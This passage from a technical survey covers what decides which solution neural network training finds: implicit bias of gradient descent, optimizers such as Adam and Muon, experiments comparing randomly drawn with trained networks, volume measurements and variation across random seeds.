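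In matrix factorisation, the filled-in table is the product of a network's N weight matrices, with no activation function between the layers. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, study gradient descent from starting weights near zero. They decompose the product into patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and show that, under the same pull from the data, a pattern's growth rate is proportional to its strength raised to the power 2 − 2/N. With one layer the power is zero, so strong patterns have no advantage. A pattern ten times as strong as another grows ten times as fast with two layers and about 22 times as fast with three. Strong patterns therefore often fit the visible cells before weak ones have grown, which leaves a matrix of low rank.

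In tests on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, when few cells were visible, networks with three or four layers filled in the missing cells much more accurately than two-layer networks. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) notes that small initial weights matter here too, because large ones can push training into the lazy regime and make the results worse.

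Arora and colleagues suspect that no simple norm captures this bias and that one has to analyse the path of training itself. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues found that it does so when many cells are visible. When few were visible, which is when the bias matters most, gradient descent found solutions with a lower effective rank but a nuclear norm above the minimum.

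Alexander and colleagues prove, also for low-rank matrices, that volume alone can fail to produce good generalisation. As the network's width k grows, the chance that guess-and-check generalises well approaches the chance that a single random draw does so while ignoring the data. For Gaussian draws, the two chances differ by at most order 1/√k.

The proof uses the fact that in a wide random network, each entry of the product matrix is a sum of many nearly independent terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing that a random matrix matches the three visible cells of the two-by-two table would then not help predict the fourth. The theorem covers networks with no activation function and those whose activation function satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh.

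To show that gradient descent does better than random draws, Alexander and colleagues use an existing theorem for two-layer networks with no activation function, which guarantees good generalisation with a probability that approaches one as the network gets wider. However, the theorem requires extremely small starting weights, and each doubling of the width lowers their permitted variance more than 10,000-fold. The two theorems therefore compare random draws with descent from almost zero, and they do not settle how well descent from an ordinary starting point would do.

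The result reverses as depth grows. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its strongest pattern dwarfs the rest. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check then recovers a rank-one target, failing with probability of order 1/d for d layers. The theorem assumes a network with no activation function. Guess-and-check succeeds here because deep random products already resemble the target, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same for targets of higher rank.

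The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements and agreed with both theorems. The trends also held for leaky ReLU, an activation function the theorems don't cover, although gradient descent generalised less well with it. Because the theorem on width fixes in advance how closely the network must fit the data, it doesn't rule out that guess-and-check would succeed at any width if the required fit were close enough.

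### Step size, noise and flat minima

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, and this rules out some minima. For the one-parameter loss ½Sx², which has its minimum at x = 0, a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. S is the curvature, or *sharpness*. If S is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, so gradient descent can settle in a minimum with sharpness 150 but not in one with sharpness 250.

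With many parameters, sharpness means the curvature in the steepest direction. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a pattern called the *edge of stability*, in which the sharpness rises to the threshold and then hovers around it. In one example, an image classifier trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely, and the training loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200 and the oscillations died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed around 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

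A small example shows why oscillation lowers sharpness. Let the loss be ½sx², where the curvature s is itself a parameter that training can change. The slope with respect to s is ½x², so each step with learning rate η lowers s by ηx²/2. Wider swings in x therefore reduce the curvature faster. Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillations to get a smooth path, which they call the *central flow*. Their equations for this path closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. The equations also show that adaptive optimizers such as RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, move towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take longer steps.

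This analysis covers only full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step. It also does not explain why sharpness rises. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate allows the increase.

Many researchers have seen the noise of small batches as a second force towards flat minima, on the idea that random kicks throw the parameters out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, find that this depends on the data. They start from earlier work showing that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

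loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient averaged over all the data is zero, but the gradient on each batch need not be. Among minima with equal loss, SGD therefore drifts to those where the batch gradients fluctuate least. Xu and colleagues solve this exactly for networks with no activation function. If the noise in the training answers is equally strong in every output, the minimum with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest. But if, for example, the network predicts temperature and rainfall, and the rainfall records are much noisier, SGD can drift to a sharper minimum even though flatter ones fit equally well. The more uneven the noise, the sharper this minimum is, with no upper limit. They saw the same trend in several kinds of small network, including transformers, and the drift stopped when they switched to full batches.

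Even where training does find flat minima, their flatness may be unrelated to the model's behaviour. The earlier loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² has equivalent minima at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), where the sharpness, 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), is 4, 8.5 and about 200. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first two but not the third, even though all three produce the same outputs.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general objection. The rescaling of ReLU weights described earlier leaves the function unchanged, but with a suitable factor it makes almost any minimum as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help if every region of parameter space counts equally. Rescaling then generates an endless series of equivalent regions, so every minimum has infinite volume and all are equally flat. (Volume under the initialisation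 distribution, as defined earlier, is always finite.)

Later researchers devised measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested such measures on image and language models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They found that the measures correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate, and poorly with generalisation. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data that came from a different source than the training data.

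The relation between volume and generalisation also depends on the amount of training data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that larger volume usually went with better generalisation within one training set, as when they compared ordinary networks with ones trained on added wrong labels. The relation reversed when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits on 1 per cent, 10 per cent and all of a set of 60,000 images. All three networks fit the smallest training set, and the one trained on all the images did best on new ones. But when they measured the volume around each network using only the smallest set, the best network had the least volume and the worst had the most. Adding data had shrunk the volume around the poor solutions faster than the volume around the good ones.

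### Grokking and weight decay

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data quickly, performs poorly on new inputs for a long time, and then improves sharply on them while the training loss stays low. The usual test case is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of inputs. It can memorise the answer for each training pair or learn a general method that also works on the other pairs.

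*Weight decay* is a common explanation for why the network memorises first and then moves to the general method. This standard technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which amounts to adding a penalty of (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the loss, for a small λ. Memorising takes extra weight for every additional training pair, while a general method needs about the same amount for any number of pairs. With enough pairs, the general method needs smaller weights, so the penalty pushes the network towards it.

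The two-weight equation shows why the second stage can be so slow. If training starts again from (3, 0), with λ = 0.01 and very small steps, the error on the training example shrinks at a rate of about 5 per unit of time. It nearly vanishes within one unit, when the weights are near (3.4, 0.8). Weight decay then moves them along the line of solutions towards (1, 2) at a rate of only 0.01. The model's answer on the new input (1, 0) is still about 2.2 after 69 units of time and takes about 500 to get close to 1. If 1 is the right answer, the model keeps improving on new inputs for hundreds of times as long as it took to fit the training data. The toy model's answer changes gradually, however, whereas accuracy in real grokking often jumps.

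Engineers add weight decay deliberately, so it isn't an implicit bias of the optimizer. It favors some solutions over others with the same training loss. Even without weight decay, a solution can change after the data are fitted, as in the slow growth of the margin that Soudry and colleagues describe.

Fan and colleagues also measured the volume around a network as it grokked modular arithmetic. The volume shrank steadily as the network went from a flat minimum to a sharp one. If that measurement is right, training during grokking moves away from the larger volume towards the solution that generalises. Their method underestimates volumes, and they note that many small minima of one kind can together have more volume than a single large one, so the result does not refute the volume hypothesis.

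### Adam, Muon and other optimizers

Most large networks train with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been. In its simplest form, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the sign of its slope matters. In the two-weight equation, both weights therefore increase equally from 0 and stop at about (1.67, 1.67), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. On the new input (1, 0), this solution returns about 1.67, while the one found by plain gradient descent returns 1.

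Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It breaks the proposed update into patterns, as in the discussion of rank, and gives them all the same strength. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, on a toy regression problem, sign-based steps and Muon reach different solutions, because sign-based steps minimise the largest single weight while Muon minimises the largest singular value. For classification, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that Adam also maximises a margin, with the size of the weights measured by their largest entry. Variants that combine Muon with other optimizers maximise a margin based on a hybrid of norms. These optimizers therefore favour solutions that are small or simple in different senses.

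In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they reach. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, starting each optimizer from the same weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, formed more compact internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW (Adam with weight decay). The researchers describe these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

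*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the clearest examples of optimizers that fit the same data but behave differently on other inputs. In networks with no activation function, gradient descent from small initial weights learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. A simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed. It trains faster, but it skips the sequence of simpler solutions that gradient descent passes through.

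In Dragutinović and colleagues' first experiment, each picture of a handwritten digit also contained one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. Either cue was enough to label the training pictures. In the test pictures, the cues conflicted, for instance a handwritten 4 with the pixel for 3. The network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, the SGD network relied on it and the Muon network made better use of the digit, so learning the strongest pattern first helps only if that pattern is the right one.

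The second experiment used seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four-item lookup task. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both fit the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35 combinations, because it had learned a representation common to all formats. The network trained with the simplified Muon had memorised the training combinations separately and failed on new ones.

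They found a similar split in a two-layer transformer that learned to count in a circle from 1 to 8 with different step sizes, so that steps of three give 1, 4, 7, 2. Training included forward steps of one, two and three, and backward steps of one and three but not two. With SGD, the transformer handled backward steps of two almost as well as forward steps of two, but with Muon it did badly on them.

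Dragutinović and colleagues designed these small tasks to have a hidden common structure, and they acknowledge that their results do not show how Muon behaves at larger scale. Developers of large models cannot simply go back to SGD, because nobody yet knows how to train reliably with it at that scale. The practical comparison is therefore between Muon and Adam, and the evidence is mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues cite work in which GPT-2, an early language model, memorised more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues for the opposite ranking. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that switching from Adam to Muon for further training causes a mismatch, which its analysis traces to the different solutions the two optimizers favour. Restricting the further training to small low-rank changes in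 the weights reduced the problem.

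## Experiments that draw networks at random instead of training them

Different optimizers can fit the same data with different solutions, but this doesn't show how much of a network's success on new inputs comes from the optimizer. One way to find out is to draw weights at random from the distribution used for initialisation and keep only the networks that fit the training data. The chance of finding a given solution then depends only on its volume, meaning the share of that distribution it takes up. If these networks do as well on new inputs as trained ones, then the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights are enough to explain generalisation. If trained networks do better, the optimizer contributes to generalisation too.

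The obstacle is the number of networks that must be drawn to find one that fits the training data. If a random network's guesses were no better than coin tosses, it would get 16 yes-or-no answers all right about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 about once in 4.3 billion. With 600 examples and ten possible answers for each, the chance would be one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Researchers have therefore either used tiny training sets or estimated volumes without drawing networks one by one.

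### Random networks that have seen no data

The simplest experiment is to set a network's parameters at random, without any training data, and see what function it computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this and found a bias towards simple functions that spans many orders of magnitude. According to Pakman and colleagues, Teney and colleagues (2024) found that the overwhelming majority of parameter settings for a given network design give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but depends on the design.

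Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by moving networks into a "chaotic" regime, where random draws give more complex functions, and the networks generalised worse. This suggests that the bias towards simple functions helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of volume. They made their tanh networks chaotic by using larger initial weights, which also alter the path of gradient descent, as they do in the models of Woodworth and colleagues.

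### Guess-and-check against SGD

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared random and trained networks function by function. For standard networks and datasets, it estimated how often SGD found a given function that fit the training data, and how probable that function was under Bayesian inference, which weights functions by volume. The two probabilities correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of the functions had most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the network's preferences among solutions. However, its Bayesian probabilities rely on an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks, so Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the result does not apply to practical networks.

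Chiang and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by running guess-and-check on real networks, and they named the volume hypothesis. They wanted to compare random and trained networks that fit the data equally well. Larger weights lower the raw loss without changing any answers, so they adjusted the loss for the size of the weights. At equal adjusted loss, random networks and SGD-trained networks had similar test errors, which seemed to show that SGD was a secondary influence.

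Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the result to the initial weights used for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly from the range −1 to 1, instead of scaling the weights to the size of each layer, as engineers normally do. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels every training example correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes and SGD in effect stops, while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training examples. Longer effective training would have moved the boundary away from them.

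In the main test, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small image classifiers by each method, all of which correctly sorted 16 handwritten digits into zeros and sevens. The random networks classified an average of 82.8 per cent of new images correctly. Networks trained with SGD averaged 83.6 per cent from Chiang and colleagues' starting weights and 96.3 per cent from properly scaled ones. The scale of the weights made no difference to guess-and-check, because it doesn't affect which class a ReLU network of this kind predicts. The random networks therefore made more than four times as many errors as the networks trained from properly scaled weights. Even when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its networks did better than random ones with the same adjusted loss.

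Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved generalisation in those trained with SGD but made little difference to the random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making them deeper hurt both to a similar degree, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They conclude that the networks that generalise well take up only a small part of the volume of all networks that fit the training data. Their evidence covers tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples, where a great many functions that generalise badly fit the data by luck.

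### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Pakman and colleagues scaled up to 600 training examples and ten classes by using networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. These settings can be grouped by how many training images and how many test images they label correctly. Among the settings that label every training image correctly, the largest group has the test accuracy that guess-and-check would most probably reach.

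Drawing settings evenly would almost never produce a perfect fit. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy level, gets around this by wandering from one setting to another and spending extra time in rare cells. If it visited each setting with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its cell, a cell with a thousand settings would get as many visits as one with a million. Nobody knows the sizes in advance, so the algorithm estimates them as it goes:

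1. Give every cell an estimated size g of 1, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and find the cell of the resulting network.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put. With estimates of 100 for the old cell and 400 for the new one, the chance of moving is one in four.
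4. Multiply the estimate of the current cell by f and add one to its count of visits.
5. Once the least visited cell has about 80 per cent of the average number of visits, set the counts back to zero, replace f by its square root, and return to step 2.

Each visit to a cell raises its estimate, which makes another visit less likely. Visits even out across cells only when the estimates are roughly proportional to the true sizes. Large values of f give rough estimates quickly, and smaller values refine them. Pakman and colleagues stopped when f had fallen to about 1.000008. The ratio of two cells' estimates then approximates the ratio of the numbers of networks in them.

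This still takes a lot of computation. They counted only networks that made at most five mistakes on the training images and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-percentage-point window containing the peak. Several walks covered overlapping parts of the window and occasionally swapped networks. The longest computation took 645 hours, with 969 million steps per walk.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which adapts gradient training to binary weights, and the Adam optimizer. Some runs used all the data at each step and others used small batches. The test images were handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The deeper model has one extra layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its main hidden layer. Each table cell gives the percentage of test images that the networks labelled correctly, in the order random / full batch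 / small batches.

| Images and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
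| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training did better in all 36 comparisons. Its lead ranged from 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and from 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues attribute the decline to shrinking differences among the perfect fits. With little data, perfect fits are plentiful and their test accuracies vary widely, and training finds unusually good ones. With more data, the perfect fits cluster around one accuracy, which is closer to what training achieves. Their counts show this clustering, as the peak became sharper with more data for every model and both sets of images.

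The decline is less clear than it looks. Between 300 and 600 examples, the lead grew in four of the twelve comparisons, although three of those increases were about a point or less, which is smaller than the variation between single training runs. A lead in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. If we count errors instead, the random base models made 1.7 times as many on digits as the full-batch ones with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two models on digits, but it fell for all three on clothing. In all six rows of the table, random networks that fit 600 examples did worse than gradient-trained networks with only 300, so at these sizes using the optimizer still helps more than doubling the data.

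Binary weights may exaggerate the difference between randomly drawn and trained networks. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews work on the binary perceptron, a single threshold unit with weights of −1 or +1. Practical algorithms can reach rare, dense clusters of its solutions, even though most solutions lie elsewhere. Counting every solution equally is therefore a poor guide to what training finds in that model. The review reports a related pattern in shallow networks with continuous weights, which have rare, very wide minima alongside far more numerous narrow ones, so binary weights may explain only part of the difference.

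### Evidence that random fits can do better

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion with similar tools. It used a Wang-Landau method on a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Here, *entropy* is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space that gives a particular training result and test result. Among the networks with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy. Deeper networks did better, whereas Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt.

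Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks with methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. They estimated how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test result. According to the abstract of the 2026 journal version, high-entropy networks generally did better than conventionally trained ones, and the advantage was larger in narrow networks.

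Pakman and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of training data, with Peleg and Hein using few examples and Yang and colleagues using many. That may be right, but gradient training was still 5 to 14 points ahead on the largest training sets that Pakman and colleagues tested. The trend would have to continue well beyond 600 examples before random networks did better. Other differences may also contribute, including the binary weights that Pakman and colleagues used. Poor training, which misled Chiang and colleagues, is a less likely explanation, since Pakman and colleagues describe the SGD runs in the rival study as highly optimised.

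Width is a plausible explanation. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the advantage of high-entropy networks disappeared once the networks were wide enough. This agrees with Alexander and colleagues' theorem that random fitting gets worse with width in matrix factorisation, but less well with the table above, where the wider model did slightly better than the base model under random sampling in five of six cases. If width is the reason, the evidence for the volume hypothesis is strongest in small, narrow networks, which are least like modern large models.

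Random sampling has also produced networks that match trained ones in test accuracy but differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares high-entropy networks with AdamW-trained networks on modular arithmetic. When both sets had to memorise additional, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW-trained ones fell to about 75 per cent. The high-entropy networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank. Most of these experiments compare solutions by test accuracy, but equal accuracy does not guarantee that two methods found the same kind of solution.

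### Measuring the volume around one network

Counting methods sample the whole parameter space and soon need too much compute. A method that needs less compute starts from a trained network and measures the volume of the region around it where the network's behaviour barely changes. Researchers pick a random direction, move the parameters along it until the change in behaviour exceeds a threshold, and record the distance r. For a network with n parameters, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

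The power n makes this average hard to estimate by random sampling. With n = 1,000, a direction in which the region reaches 1 per cent further contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average. A few long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain method can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. Adam's running record of the size of each weight's slopes helps identify the flat directions with little extra computation. Because the method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

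Scherlis and Belrose used this method to estimate the chance that a randomly drawn network would behave like the trained Pythia 31M. They put it at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), allowing an average difference of 0.01 nats between the two networks' predicted probabilities. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The volume of parameter space occupied by matching networks fell rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly, which fits the idea that a network needs a longer description as it learns more.

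A number this small does not count against the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative volumes of solutions with similar training loss. Every trained language model presumably occupies a minute region. To compare such solutions, researchers use *poisoned* networks, following a procedure from Huang and colleagues (2020). They train these networks to do well on the real training data and badly on a separate set of images, for example by adding those images with wrong labels. Poisoned networks can match normal networks on the real training data, but they do worse on new images.

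Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters both normally and with poison. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, and it fell below the normal network's only at about 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison images also diverged sharply. They attribute this to poison only slowing learning at first, then reducing volume once the network memorises the extra wrong answers. The volumes differed even when they measured them on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements could eventually help detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

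Fan and colleagues obtained the same result with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3 per cent of the training set was enough to shrink the volume noticeably, although some of the photograph classifiers were exceptions when only a few such images were added. Equal amounts of correctly labelled data shrank it less.

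As expected, a poisoned network has a smaller volume, because it has to fit the wrong labels as well as the real ones. But the total volume of bad solutions also depends on how many ways there are to poison the network. With 200 additional images and nine possible wrong labels for each, there are 9²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹¹, ways. Bad solutions could therefore fill more space in total than the good one even if each had only 1/10¹⁹⁰ of its volume. The experiments compare individual regions and don't add up all the regions of each kind.

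The same gap between individual and total volume affects the results on larger datasets. For image classifiers, Fan and colleagues found a regular relation between the number of training examples D and the longest distance r that they could move from the trained network before the loss passed their threshold:

r ∝ D^α

For a standard network on handwritten digits, α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. In a network with 10,000 parameters, that would cut the volume by a factor of about 10^1,800. The relation held over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. As in the earlier digit experiment, the better solutions from larger datasets always had less volume than the one that training found.

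The pattern did not hold for modular arithmetic or for a task with points on a spiral. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from still larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that the small solutions might be so numerous that together they fill more space than the larger ones. That could be right, but it can't be checked with their method, and the explanation makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time.

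Measurements of local and total volume seem to disagree about grokking. Fan and colleagues saw the volume around a network shrink as it learned to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds that solutions that generalise occupy more volume in total than those that don't, by an even wider margin than in earlier work. Both findings can be true if the networks that generalise occupy many small regions. The paper compares the initial memorisation to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into their preferred arrangement. An experimental optimizer based on Wang-Landau sampling removed the long delay before generalisation and found solutions that generalised despite having large weights, so generalising in these tasks does not require small weights.

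Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct test, which is to measure the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would approximate the probability that training produces the behaviour, without assuming that training reaches larger regions of low-loss solutions from more starting points.

### From image classifiers to language models and agents

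The sampling experiments rely on networks that fit their training data perfectly, which large language models do not. Drawing networks at random until one fits is infeasible even for Pythia 31M. Local volume measurements are feasible at that size, but Scherlis and Belrose followed a single Pythia training run and did not compare language models that had equal loss but behaved differently. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether their relation between volume and data holds for language modelling.

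The question tested with images is also easier than the one about goals, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and each has one correct label. A poisoned classifier resembles a dog that goes to its bed in every training session but wanders aimlessly in any new room. The volume results give some reason to think that training seldom produces such a dog, but no reason to expect "go to the bed" rather than "go to the corner", since both rules are simple and either might fill a large share of parameter space. Comparing them would require training networks on tasks where two goals earn the same reward and measuring the volume of the solutions that pursue each, and the image experiments include nothing equivalent.

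Counting solutions leaves out the effect of exploration in reinforcement learning. An image classifier's training set is fixed, but an agent's experience depends on the actions it tries. The agent in the grid world of *Q-Learning Lab* learned to walk to the pit because it had explored too little to find that the goal was worth more. If guess-and-check accepted only agents with the highest obtainable reward, it would reject every agent that walks to the pit, however much of parameter space such agents fill.

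## What happens when the same training is repeated

Random draws leave out whatever training itself contributes, including exploration. Running training many times shows more directly which solutions it finds. Researchers keep the network design, data and settings fixed, change only the random seed, and test every copy twice, once on held-out examples from the same source as the training data and once on kinds of inputs that training did not cover, where the data give little guidance. The differences between copies directly measure path dependence.

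### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. All 100 copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

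On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a syntax test that detects when models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. It wrongly implies that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The worst copy used the shortcut every time, and the best was only modestly better than chance.

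The copies' results were fairly consistent in five of the syntax test's six categories. Nearly all the variation came from sentences that reuse the same words in a different order.

McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 2018, that is closer to the example of the dog with the bed in the corner. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. With some types, every copy learned the same rule, while with others, some copies mostly followed one rule and some the other. So even when the data favor neither rule, a network's design can determine which one it learns, though with some designs this depends on chance.

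### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, not just on the training data. They contrast this with failures caused by the data. For example, a classifier of skin lesions learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped it predict the labels, so one would expect every seed to produce the same fault, as with the mislabelled newsletters in the spam filter. Repeating the training can tell the two kinds apart, because only underspecification makes the fault vary from copy to copy.

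Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated both stages of training for the language model BERT. They ran pretraining, the long first stage on a large body of general text, five times, then fine-tuned each of the five resulting models 20 times. On a task that involved rating how similar two sentences are, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the models differed greatly in how far they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and American employment statistics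 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar associations, so fine-tuning had not removed the effects of chance events in pretraining.

Some of the variation between seeds is luck, because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation came from real differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar check on a classifier of skin conditions, and chance could explain the extra variation for three of the four skin types they tested. A range of 0 to 66 per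 cent is far too wide for chance to explain.

### Which part of the history matters

Researchers can separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order by changing one and holding the other fixed. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) proposes a more general protocol, which compares the functions produced by two runs that share a seed and differ in a single intervention, such as resetting the optimizer's running averages or swapping a stretch of the data.

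The random initial weights and the random order of the data can each affect the result of training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) slightly perturbs a network's initial weights and argues that training is highly sensitive to such changes. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that the order of the data affects which valley of the loss landscape a run ends in. It cites a 2023 analysis by Beneventano, which found that each ordering of the same examples gives SGD a slightly different implicit bias.

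Training can also remove the effect of the starting weights. In the two-weight equation, the solution that plain gradient descent reaches from (3, 0) depends on that starting point, while weight decay slowly moves every run to the same solution. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) measures how much the scale of the starting weights still affects the trained network, and concludes that initialisation matters exactly when the training procedure preserves its influence.

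### Repeated runs of language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

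κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between copies (κ) peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, a κ of 0.5 means that two copies give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. The models are weak and get many questions wrong, so part of the disagreement may come from questions where they are nearly guessing.

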